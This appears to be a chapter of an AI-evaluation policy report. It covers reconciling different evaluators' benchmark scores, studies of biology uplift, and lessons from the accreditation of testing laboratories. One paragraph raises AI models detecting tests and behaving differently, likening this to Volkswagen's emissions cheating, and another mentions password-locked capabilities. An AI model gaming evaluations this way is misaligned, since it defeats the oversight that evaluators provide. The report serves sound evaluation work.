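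## Comparing two evaluators' results and finding why they differ

If the institute finds an outside evaluator with other evidence, their results may differ. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases where several organisations reported the same metric. The institute then has to work out whether chance could explain the gap and, if not, what caused it.

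Three government institutes compared their test results in autumn 2024, in the Network's first joint exercise. They tested the same model on the same public benchmarks and met every week, but some of their scores still differed by more than 9 points.

### How three institutes got different scores for one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so it accepted that models already scored near the top on two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0.

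GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave).

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Prompts for SQuAD 2.0 |
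|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, no examples, step-by-step reasoning |

On the arithmetic test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted (parsed) the final answer from the model's text in different ways. A parser that expects "18", for instance, may reject "$18.00". They also found that they had set different token limits for the reasoning.

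The correction raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, or about 83 of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set. Anyone who read only the first score would have underestimated Llama's ability at arithmetic.

The reading scores differed for another reason. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompts mattered, and the US team spent extra time optimising its own. So 82.7 is the best estimate of what the model can do, and 73.3 is closer to what someone would get from a quick, simple prompt. The Network suggests reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies, which would have been more informative than any one of the three scores.

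Evaluators tend to look for bugs when their results disagree and stop when the results agree, so they can miss a fault they all share. They should also read some logs from results that matched, and publish the original score next to the corrected one, as the Network did for Singapore.

### Whether the gap is larger than chance

Measurement scientists distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories run the test with their own staff and equipment. An evaluator's results can have good repeatability and poor reproducibility. The British institute could probably have run its reading test ten times and got about 73 each time, without getting any closer to the American 82.7.

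Laboratories that measure the same sample in a proficiency test often compare their results using the normalised error:

E<sub>n</sub> = (x₁ − x₂)/√(U₁² + U₂²).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and each U is half the width of that result's 95% confidence interval. If E<sub>n</sub> is above 1 or below −1, the results differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain.

The British and American arithmetic scores differ by 1.6 points. The Network's report doesn't specify whether the ± figures are 95% half-widths or standard errors. If they are half-widths, the magnitude of E<sub>n</sub> is 1.6/√(0.6² + 0.5²), or 2.05, which is a clear disagreement. If they are standard errors, the half-widths are about twice as large and the magnitude falls to 1.02, which is borderline.

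Here the reader can work out what the ± figures mean, because the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,319 questions, that gives 0.6 points for the British score and 0.5 for the American one, the same as the published figures. The ± figures are therefore almost certainly standard errors, and 1.02 is the right value. A reader can't do this for a more complicated test, so evaluators should always say what their ± figures mean.

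By the same formula, the magnitude of E<sub>n</sub> between Singapore's scores and the US's was about 3.3 before the correction and 0.1 after it.

For reading comprehension, the magnitude between Britain and the US is 9.4 even if the ± figures are standard errors. The standard deviation of the three institutes' scores is about 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated errors. With only three values, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 30 points, and the institutes deliberately varied their prompts. But someone with only the British result might have taken "± 0.4" to mean that other institutes would also get about 73, when the other two scores were 4 and 9 points higher.

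### The same questions or similar ones

E<sub>n</sub> also has a weakness when both evaluators used the same questions. A distinction in NIST's AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions similar to those in the set.

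Suppose a model always solves the same 50 of 100 questions and always fails the rest. It will score 50% every time, so its benchmark accuracy is certain. But the evaluator could have picked a different 100 questions, and the model might well have scored 40% or 60% on those. Its generalized accuracy is therefore uncertain by about 10 points either way, and rerunning the same questions won't reduce that uncertainty. If the model instead had a 50% chance of solving each question, its score would also vary by about 10 points either way between runs, and averaging ten runs per question would reduce that to about 3 points.

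The usual standard error, which the British and American figures match, is right for generalized accuracy. NIST points out that it is too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from the evaluator's choice of questions. If Britain and the US used the same questions, that variation did not contribute to the difference between their results, so an E<sub>n</sub> of 1.02 probably understates how far the results disagree.

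A better check is to count the questions on which the two results differ. The British score implies about 69 wrong answers and the American one about 48. Suppose the model got 40 of these wrong in both tests. Then it failed 29 questions only in the British test and 8 only in the American one. If chance alone separated the tests, those 37 questions should split about evenly. The test statistic is

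(29 − 8)/√(29 + 8),

or about 3.5, and anything above 2 is hard to put down to chance. If the two sets of wrong answers didn't overlap at all, the statistic would be only 1.9. But hard questions tend to defeat a model in any set-up, so a large overlap is more likely. Some difference in method therefore probably remained after the debugging, though at 1.6 points it hardly matters for most decisions.

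When two evaluators use different questions, as they often do with private tests, the institute needs the wider intervals for generalized accuracy. The wider intervals can change the conclusion. NIST notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues' statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one example, a group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles, one about tables and the other about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, the AI models were more consistent when repeating the same table question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator would therefore measure the AI models better by adding more table questions and repeating runs on the fallacy questions.

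### Where to look for the cause

Once the institute knows that chance is an unlikely explanation, it can look for the cause in the following order.

| Check | What to compare | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version | The snapshot, numerical precision and host, and the edition of the test | Match the identifiers. If they differ, both scores may be right. |
| 2. Logs | Results for each question | Read the runs where one evaluator recorded a success and the other a failure. |
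| 3. Parsing | How each program found the answer | Run both programs on both sets of saved outputs. |
| 4. Budget | Limits on tokens, steps and time | Count the runs that hit a limit, and repeat some with a higher one. |
| 5. Prompts | Instructions, examples, tools and scaffold | Swap the prompts on a sample of questions. |
| 6. Scoring | The answer key, partial credit, number of attempts and treatment of cheating | Score both sets of outputs under both rules. |
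| 7. Question asked | What each test measures | Write down in one sentence what each result shows. |

Checking in this order saves effort. Comparing prompts is pointless if the evaluators tested different models, and evaluators can often tell from the logs which of the later checks to do first. An institute without access to the model can still check parsing and scoring, because both need only saved outputs.

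Where possible, the institute should first test each change alone. It should then test the changes together, because causes can combine. For example, if a parser rejects long answers, raising the token limit may do nothing until someone fixes the parser. If the institute tested only the limit, it could wrongly conclude that the limit didn't matter.

Prompts can also cause differences that seem to come from the model. In the joint exercise, the US institute tested Llama on multiple-choice questions in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, so part of the gap may come from mixing two languages in one prompt. The Network suggested writing the examples in each tested language next time, which would show how much of the gap remains.

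### Repeating part of a test

When the institute can't tell from the logs why the results differ, it can rerun a sample of the questions. It should wait until the evaluator's results are final and then choose the questions at random. If it retests only the surprisingly high scores, some will fall simply because chance raised them the first time. It should also decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a failed replication.

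The institute should first try to reproduce the result with the evaluator's own prompts, budget and scorer. If it can't, something is missing from the report or wrong with the test. If it succeeds, it should run the same sample with its own set-up to see how much the result depends on the evaluator's choices.

The sample size depends on what the institute wants to find. It can look for scoring mistakes by reading transcripts, without rerunning the model. If it reads 59 random transcripts and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the transcripts contain one.

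To check a score by rerunning questions, it needs roughly

n = 8D/d²

questions. Here *d* is the smallest difference in scores that the institute wants to detect, and *D* is the share of questions on which the two evaluators get different results. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The institute can estimate *D* from a pilot of about 50 questions.

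Singapore's first arithmetic score was 6.5 points below the American one. If the two institutes had disagreed on 8% of the questions, a sample of about 150 questions would have been enough to detect the gap. Detecting the remaining gap of 1.6 points between Britain and the US, with disagreement on 4% of the questions, would have required 1,250 questions, nearly the whole test. A partial replication can catch a broken parser, but it can't confirm small differences.

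Evaluators test a model on a simulated network by repeating runs rather than sampling questions. Each evaluator would need about 40 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 30% one. If AISI has made ten runs and our institute makes another ten, we will be able to detect only a very large difference.

### CAISI and DeepSeek on the same model

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published scores suggesting that its open-weight model V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April 2026 and concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

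The model version probably doesn't explain the difference. CAISI ran the published model itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so its copy probably wasn't faulty. SemiAnalysis lists a later checkpoint, labelled 0813, under the same model name, so anyone repeating the comparison now should check the version again.

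CAISI measured V4 Pro at 74% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Techyon's *Analyzing the Performance Gap* gives 80.6% but doesn't say who measured it. CAISI says that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Anyone can download V4 Pro and test how much the set-up changes its score. If two set-ups disagreed on 12% of the tasks, running both on about 220 of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be enough to detect a gap of 6.6 points. But CAISI's set-up probably lowered Opus 4.6's score too, so the set-up doesn't explain much of the disagreement about which model is better.

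Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as CAISI's own results show.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% |
| Three mathematics contests | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% |
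| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |

In science and mathematics, CAISI's results support DeepSeek's claim. V4 Pro did much worse on the last three tests, none of which were in DeepSeek's report. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked tests because V4 Pro did badly on them. It could still have favoured skills in which it expected American models to lead.

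The pattern may have arisen because the public tests were in V4 Pro's training data or because DeepSeek trained the model for them. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held out from the public, which fits that explanation. But CAISI doesn't list the hacking test as held out, and V4 Pro did badly on that too. V4 Pro is probably also weaker at long agentic tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

CAISI combines the tests into one score, on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scores 800 ± 28 and Opus 4.6 scores 999 ± 27. CAISI states that these are 95% intervals, so E<sub>n</sub> has a magnitude of 5.1 and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. But the intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of tests. CAISI weights five subjects equally, and an evaluator that gave more weight to mathematics would find a smaller gap with the same data.

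CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to lead, and DeepSeek wants customers. According to NIST, CAISI also found Chinese models behind American ones in its first evaluation of DeepSeek models and in its test of Kimi K2 Thinking. Because all three conclusions come from the same evaluator, they don't independently confirm each other. But CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result it had no obvious political reason to publicise.

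The hacking result matters more to the energy ministry than the eight-month lag, but it has the most caveats. CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks. It also capped each attempt at 1 million weighted tokens, CAISI's own unit, so an attacker who used more might do better. The institute can compare this result with AISI's results for V4 Pro, which come from different hacking tasks and from simulated networks.

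CAISI and AISI later jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The benchmark has only 41 tasks, so the gap is about three tasks, and the score alone is weak evidence that Kimi K3 is better. Kimi K3 also got further in "The Last Ones", averaging 17 steps to GLM-5.2's 11.

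The evidence that Kimi K3 trails the best models is much stronger. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target, the most serious stage of an exploit, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. But since the institutes ran the evaluation jointly, their agreement doesn't show that two evaluators working separately would get the same result.

### High virology scores and disappointing novices

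Suppose the health ministry now asks the institute whether AI models help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Two kinds of evidence on this question seem to conflict.

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of written questions about problems in virology experiments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. METR (2026) says that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

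The laboratory evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

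A third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), connects the two by giving novices the written test, with and without access to models.

| What the study measured | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written virology questions: models alone and human experts | about 52% | about 22% |
| Written virology questions: novices | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Three core laboratory tasks: novices | 5.2% | 6.6% |

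The institute can stop at the last of its seven checks, because these studies measured different things. The first tested what knowledge models contain, the second whether novices can get that knowledge out of them, and the third whether novices can use it in the lab. A model could do very well on the first test and still give novices little help in the lab.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

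In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, so the trial may understate how much a novice would gain today.

The trial is also weaker evidence against uplift than the completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6% make it appear. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made novices much less likely to finish or more than twice as likely.

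Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.16 from the written-test study, which is a ratio of odds. In the written study, novices' accuracy across all the benchmarks rose from about 5% to over 17%, a success-rate ratio of about 3.5. That is still much larger than the laboratory ratio, but the studies used different tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

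Even the expert baseline depends on which version of the test is used. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an average human score of 40% on a set of 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, the group behind the Virology Capabilities Test. The institute shouldn't compare a model's 52% on one version with the human average of 40% on another.

A trial with human participants may also measure only written work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a virus. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so the result belongs with the written tests.

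The institute can tell the health ministry that models from mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help with laboratory work, and that high test scores overstate that help. It can't say the same of current models, or of trained biologists, whom the trial didn't include. A future trial that found much more uplift could change this advice. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

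Repeating the whole trial for every new model isn't practical. It cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with written tests in between. The institute could also take a random sample of the questions that participants asked in 2025, put them to a current model, and have biologists mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would show whether the current model still makes the errors that held participants back, though not whether a novice could carry out its advice.

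## How testing laboratories came to accept each other's results

An American company that imports painted toys from China relies on a short test report, without inspecting the laboratory that tested the paint or repeating its measurements. Most of the time, the American regulator relies on the report too. Our institute can't treat an AI evaluation this way. The toy report is more trustworthy because laboratories and governments have spent about fifty years building a system of checks on the people who write such reports.

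### What stands behind a laboratory report

The system starts with ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. To meet it, a laboratory needs trained staff, calibrated equipment and methods it has shown to work. It must also know how uncertain its results are and keep anyone with an interest in a result from influencing it. The standard doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a laboratory that measures lead in paint and one that measures radio signals from phones can both use it.

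An accreditation body then assesses the laboratory and accredits it only for named tests, so accreditation for radio tests does not show that a laboratory can test paint. In June 2026 the American accreditation body IAS (2026) issued a laboratory in Shenzhen an 11-page certificate with columns for the field of testing, the material, the property measured and the method.

Accreditation bodies check each other by peer evaluation. A team from other countries' accreditation bodies reads the documents of the body under evaluation, visits its office and watches it assess laboratories. European Cooperation for Accreditation's *MLA Report 2025* records 17 of these evaluations in 2025. They took 1,123 person-days, or about 66 each, and the teams found 106 failures to meet requirements. Once a body passes, national authorities in the European Economic Area must accept reports from any laboratory it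 has accredited.

The teams found six faults per evaluation, which suggests that they do look for problems. But the European group suspended a member only once between 2021 and 2025, and evaluators know that the people they are judging may soon evaluate them in turn.

Accreditation shows that a laboratory should be able to get the right answer. A proficiency test shows whether it does. The organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the expected value. The organiser then scores each laboratory by

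z = (x − X)/σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the expected value and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score beyond 3 in either direction usually counts as a failure. Suppose the sample is powdered paint with 100 parts per million of lead, and σ is 8. A laboratory that reports 76 scores −3. If it always reads 24% too low, it will measure a toy with 110 parts per million at about 84 and pass it, although the American limit is 90. (When laboratories state their uncertainties, organisers can use the normalised error instead.)

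If the organiser takes X from the average of all the laboratories, an error they share will go unnoticed. Laboratories therefore also use reference materials, such as paint whose lead content a specialist producer has certified. The producer can trace the certified value back to standard units through a documented series of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty. Organisers of proficiency tests and producers of reference materials can also get accreditation. In 2025, European bodies had issued 268 certificates to organisers and 90 to producers.

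The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run the worldwide version of this system. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over both roles, with a single recognition arrangement. Existing accreditations remain valid, and regional groups such as the European one still support the peer evaluations.

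### How one report crosses a border

Suppose a factory in Shenzhen makes painted toy trains for an importer in Los Angeles. The report on the paint passes through these steps:

1. A local laboratory measures the lead in the paint and reports 40 parts per million.
2. The importer checks that the laboratory is on the list kept by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), and that the listing covers the rule on lead in paint.
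3. The laboratory got on the list by showing CPSC an ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation that names that rule or test method. The accreditation had to come from a body that had signed ILAC's recognition arrangement, which means that other accreditation bodies had evaluated it.
4. The importer certifies the trains on the strength of the report and sells them.
5. CPSC can still test the trains itself, and can take the laboratory off its list.

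CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) sets extra conditions for some accredited laboratories. A manufacturer's laboratory must prove that it has protections against undue influence, and a government laboratory must meet five additional criteria.

In January 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its acceptance of four laboratories in China (CPSC, 2026). It had found that the laboratories issued unreliable or falsified reports, hid the loss of their international accreditation, or certified products that later failed independent tests. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CPSC Withdraws Accreditation from Chinese Labs* quotes the commission's "longstanding concerns about structural weaknesses in the global laboratory accreditation system".

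In an earlier case, CPSC concluded that a manufacturer had unduly influenced another laboratory, Shenzhen LCS. Part of the evidence was a penalty that a Chinese authority had imposed on the laboratory in June 2021 for false test reports. CPSC did not withdraw its acceptance until December 2023, so American importers could rely on the laboratory for two and a half years after the penalty.

### What each arrangement accepts

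The toy importer relies on a measurement, and the regulator sets the limit. Under other arrangements, the receiving country accepts more than a measurement.

Chemical regulation separates testing from interpretation most clearly. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires each member country to accept safety test data from any other, if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. Each country still interprets the results for itself, so two governments can accept the same study of a pesticide and reach opposite decisions about whether to allow its sale. The system now covers 38 OECD members and seven other countries, and the OECD estimates that it saves about €309 million a year.

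Good laboratory practice is mostly about records. A named study director signs a plan before the study begins and records any departure from it. The laboratory archives the raw data, and quality assurance staff who took no part in the study check that everyone followed the rules. American regulators introduced such rules in the 1970s after finding that a large commercial laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had invented data. According to the Government of Canada, the duty to accept another country's data has applied since 1989 only if that country inspects its laboratories and audits studies.

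The CB Scheme covers electrical goods. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes it as an agreement among countries and certification organisations. If a certification body in one country has tested a kettle against an international safety standard, a body in another country can use the test report to certify the kettle, and test only for local differences such as voltage. NEMA's *IECEE CB Scheme* notes that a body can issue and accept certificates only for the standards it is officially recognised for. The certifiers also audit each other, according to BSI, a British certifier.

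The Common Criteria arrangement covers the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, so its subject is the closest to AI evaluation. An evaluator examines a product at one of seven assurance levels. Higher levels require deeper study of the product's design and resistance to attack. By December 2024 the arrangement had 33 participants, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, though some, including Belgium and Jordan, accept certificates but can't issue them.

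Participants originally accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. The 2014 version lowered the general limit to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office. Participants also accept certificates if the evaluator strictly followed a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements they agreed for one type of product. The change was meant to make results comparable and reproducible, which is difficult at the higher levels because they leave more to the evaluator's judgement. A country may refuse to recognise a certificate for a product that will protect classified information.

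Countries with closer ties can accept more of each other's results. The EU now has its own certification scheme, which covers deeper evaluations, and Sweden's certification body CSEC has published procedures for running the two side by side.

An AI test that depends on weeks of skilled elicitation resembles an evaluation at the higher levels. Under the worldwide arrangement, even allied governments with a common rulebook largely stopped accepting each other's evaluations at those levels.

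| Arrangement | What members accept | Main condition | What each country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | Data from safety tests on chemicals | The laboratory used OECD methods, and its government inspects it | The judgement of whether the chemical is safe enough |
| CB Scheme | Test reports and certificates for electrical goods | The certifier has recognition for that standard | Declared national differences |
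| Common Criteria | Security certificates, generally up to level 2 | An authorised participant issued the certificate | The choice of products for classified information |
| EU–US agreement on medicines | Inspections of medicine factories | Each side has assessed the other's inspectors | Approval of the medicine, and the right to inspect anyway |

### Twenty-one years to accept a factory inspection

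The EU and the US signed the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* in 1998. It covered telecoms equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, medical devices, medicine factories and pleasure boats. It required each side to let the other's laboratories and inspectors check products against the importing side's standards. Neither side had to change its rules, and the agreement ruled out any general acceptance of the other side's standards.

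Only the agreement's parts on telecoms, interference and boats were working by 2003, and the part on boats lapsed in 2006 after the EU added rules on noise and emissions. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) attributes the failures to several causes, including large differences between the two sides' rules and independent agencies that may not have acted in the spirit of the agreement.

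On electrical safety, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, insisted on visiting European laboratories itself, although the agreement required it to rely on European authorities for that. It also rejected applications because they were incomplete or in the wrong language. The EU suspended the electrical safety part through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), although Correia de Brito and colleagues write that neither side did. The part on medical devices failed because the two sides classified risks differently and never finished the activities that were supposed to build confidence.

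Efforts to recognize inspections of medicine factories also stalled at first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought it had to examine every EU country's laws and inspectors separately, and didn't finish in the three years allowed. The two sides started again in May 2014. This time the FDA also observed audits, in addition to reading documents. In each audit, inspectors from two EU countries assessed the inspectorate of a third. The FDA had observed 14 by March 2017, according to RAPS (2017), a professional body for regulatory staff.

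The EU recognised the FDA in June 2017, about three years after the restart. The FDA recognised its first eight EU countries that November, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017). The FDA recognised Slovakia, the last of the 28 member states, on 11 July 2019. Its assessments took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. EU importers could then stop retesting batches of human medicines from the US if the manufacturer had done the tests there.

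The FDA assessed European authorities separately for veterinary medicines and finished the last of these assessments in May 2026. In practice, the agreement still does not cover human vaccines. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) says that either side may still inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time.

In 2004 the EU and the US also agreed to accept each other's approvals of ships' equipment. This was relatively easy because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization, so each only had to decide whether the other could apply them.

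### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators accept more than each other's data. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an American aircraft, regulators in other countries normally approve it after reviewing only selected parts of the design. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and Europe's regulator, EASA, approved it the same month. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

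In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing hadn't submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers didn't.

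The FAA had also delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to check designs on its behalf. A panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing gave the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees doing the FAA's work.

Foreign regulators relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing, so approvals from dozens of countries would nearly all have rested on the same safety analysis. That analysis also described an earlier version of the system. The same problem arises when people quote an evaluation of an early snapshot of an AI model as if it applied to the finished model.

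After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March, while the FAA was still calling it airworthy. The EU followed on 12 March and the US on 13 March. EASA then did its own review, including test flights, and didn't let the MAX return until January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA had. Unlike the FAA, it also let pilots silence a distracting false alarm. China took until December 2021 to approve the changes. These regulators kept cooperating with the FAA but no longer treated its conclusion as enough for this aircraft.

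### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, companies called notified bodies assess medical devices such as breast implants before sale. A manufacturer chooses and pays one of them. Once the manufacturer has a certificate, it can sell the device throughout the EU, and no other member country can repeat the assessment first.

The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP hid the industrial silicone and showed the auditors records for the approved gel.

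TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess PIP's design documents and quality system, and it didn't test any implants or look at the purchase records. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to do either, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. Surgeons and patients were wrong if they took the certificate to mean that someone had checked what was in the implants.

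French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. The FDA, which didn't accept European certificates, had already inspected the factory in 2000 and written to PIP about serious manufacturing faults in a different type of implant. European authorities had no arrangement requiring them to act on such a letter.

The EU has since tightened the rules. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the product. Experts from other countries also help assess the notified bodies.

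### What AI evaluation lacks

The successes and failures point to six preconditions for relying on someone else's test.

| Precondition | What went wrong without it | State of AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A stable object | Boeing changed MCAS, and key FAA engineers didn't know | Met for open weights, doubtful for closed models |
| An agreed method | The EU and US couldn't agree on how to class medical devices | Drafts for automated tests, little for agents or behaviour |
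| Demonstrated competence | The FDA wouldn't rely on European inspectors until it had watched audits of them | Missing, apart from a few experiments |
| Comparable incentives | A manufacturer influenced Shenzhen LCS | Uneven |
| A right to check | TÜV Rheinland saw only what PIP had prepared | Missing for most evaluators |
| A way to suspend recognition | Laboratories hid their lost accreditation | Missing |

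AI evaluators have an advantage over laboratories in older fields because copies of a model's weights can be identical to the last digit, whereas even two scoops of the same paint differ slightly. Ten institutes could download the same open-weight model and have a better sample for proficiency testing than any chemist. With a closed model, they would depend on the developer to give all ten the same snapshot.

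Unlike paint, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI evaluator would need similar evidence from real use, and most of that evidence belongs to the developer.

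The lack of agreed methods is more serious. The OECD has over 160 test guidelines for chemicals, but the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover agentic tests. If an AI institute applied for accreditation to test whether a model can take over a company network, the accreditation body would have no agreed method to list. Even on school arithmetic, the Network's members at first got quite different scores for the same model.

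Competence is hard to demonstrate without a method. The Network's joint exercises resemble proficiency tests, except that nobody knew the right answer in advance. A model with a skill that researchers have locked behind a password is closer to a reference material, because the researchers know what a good evaluator should find. However, nobody has certified a set of such models for evaluators to practise on.

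Testing can work even when the tester has a conflict of interest. Manufacturers pay for toy tests too, but this is manageable because someone else can test the same toy. Government AI institutes, however, are in a position like the FAA's, since the American one tests models from companies whose success its government wants. A foreign institute should assume that this affects which tests get done and who gets access, even if every published result is reported honestly.

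It could tolerate that if it had a right to check. CPSC can buy a toy in a shop, and the FDA can send inspectors to a factory in Germany. The EU AI Office can demand information from developers, but our institute can't, and in September even AISI briefly lost early access to new American models. The right to check is the hardest missing element to supply by technical work, because developers and their governments would have to give up some control.

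A way to suspend recognition would be the easiest to create. At present no AI evaluator has formal recognition to lose. Toy importers can check a list, but bodies that receive AI safety results stop trusting one only when they happen to hear that something was wrong with it. The ministry that asked about Cooling Tower in April, for example, would have had to notice AISI's new result in May on its own.

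### Whether it is too early for standards

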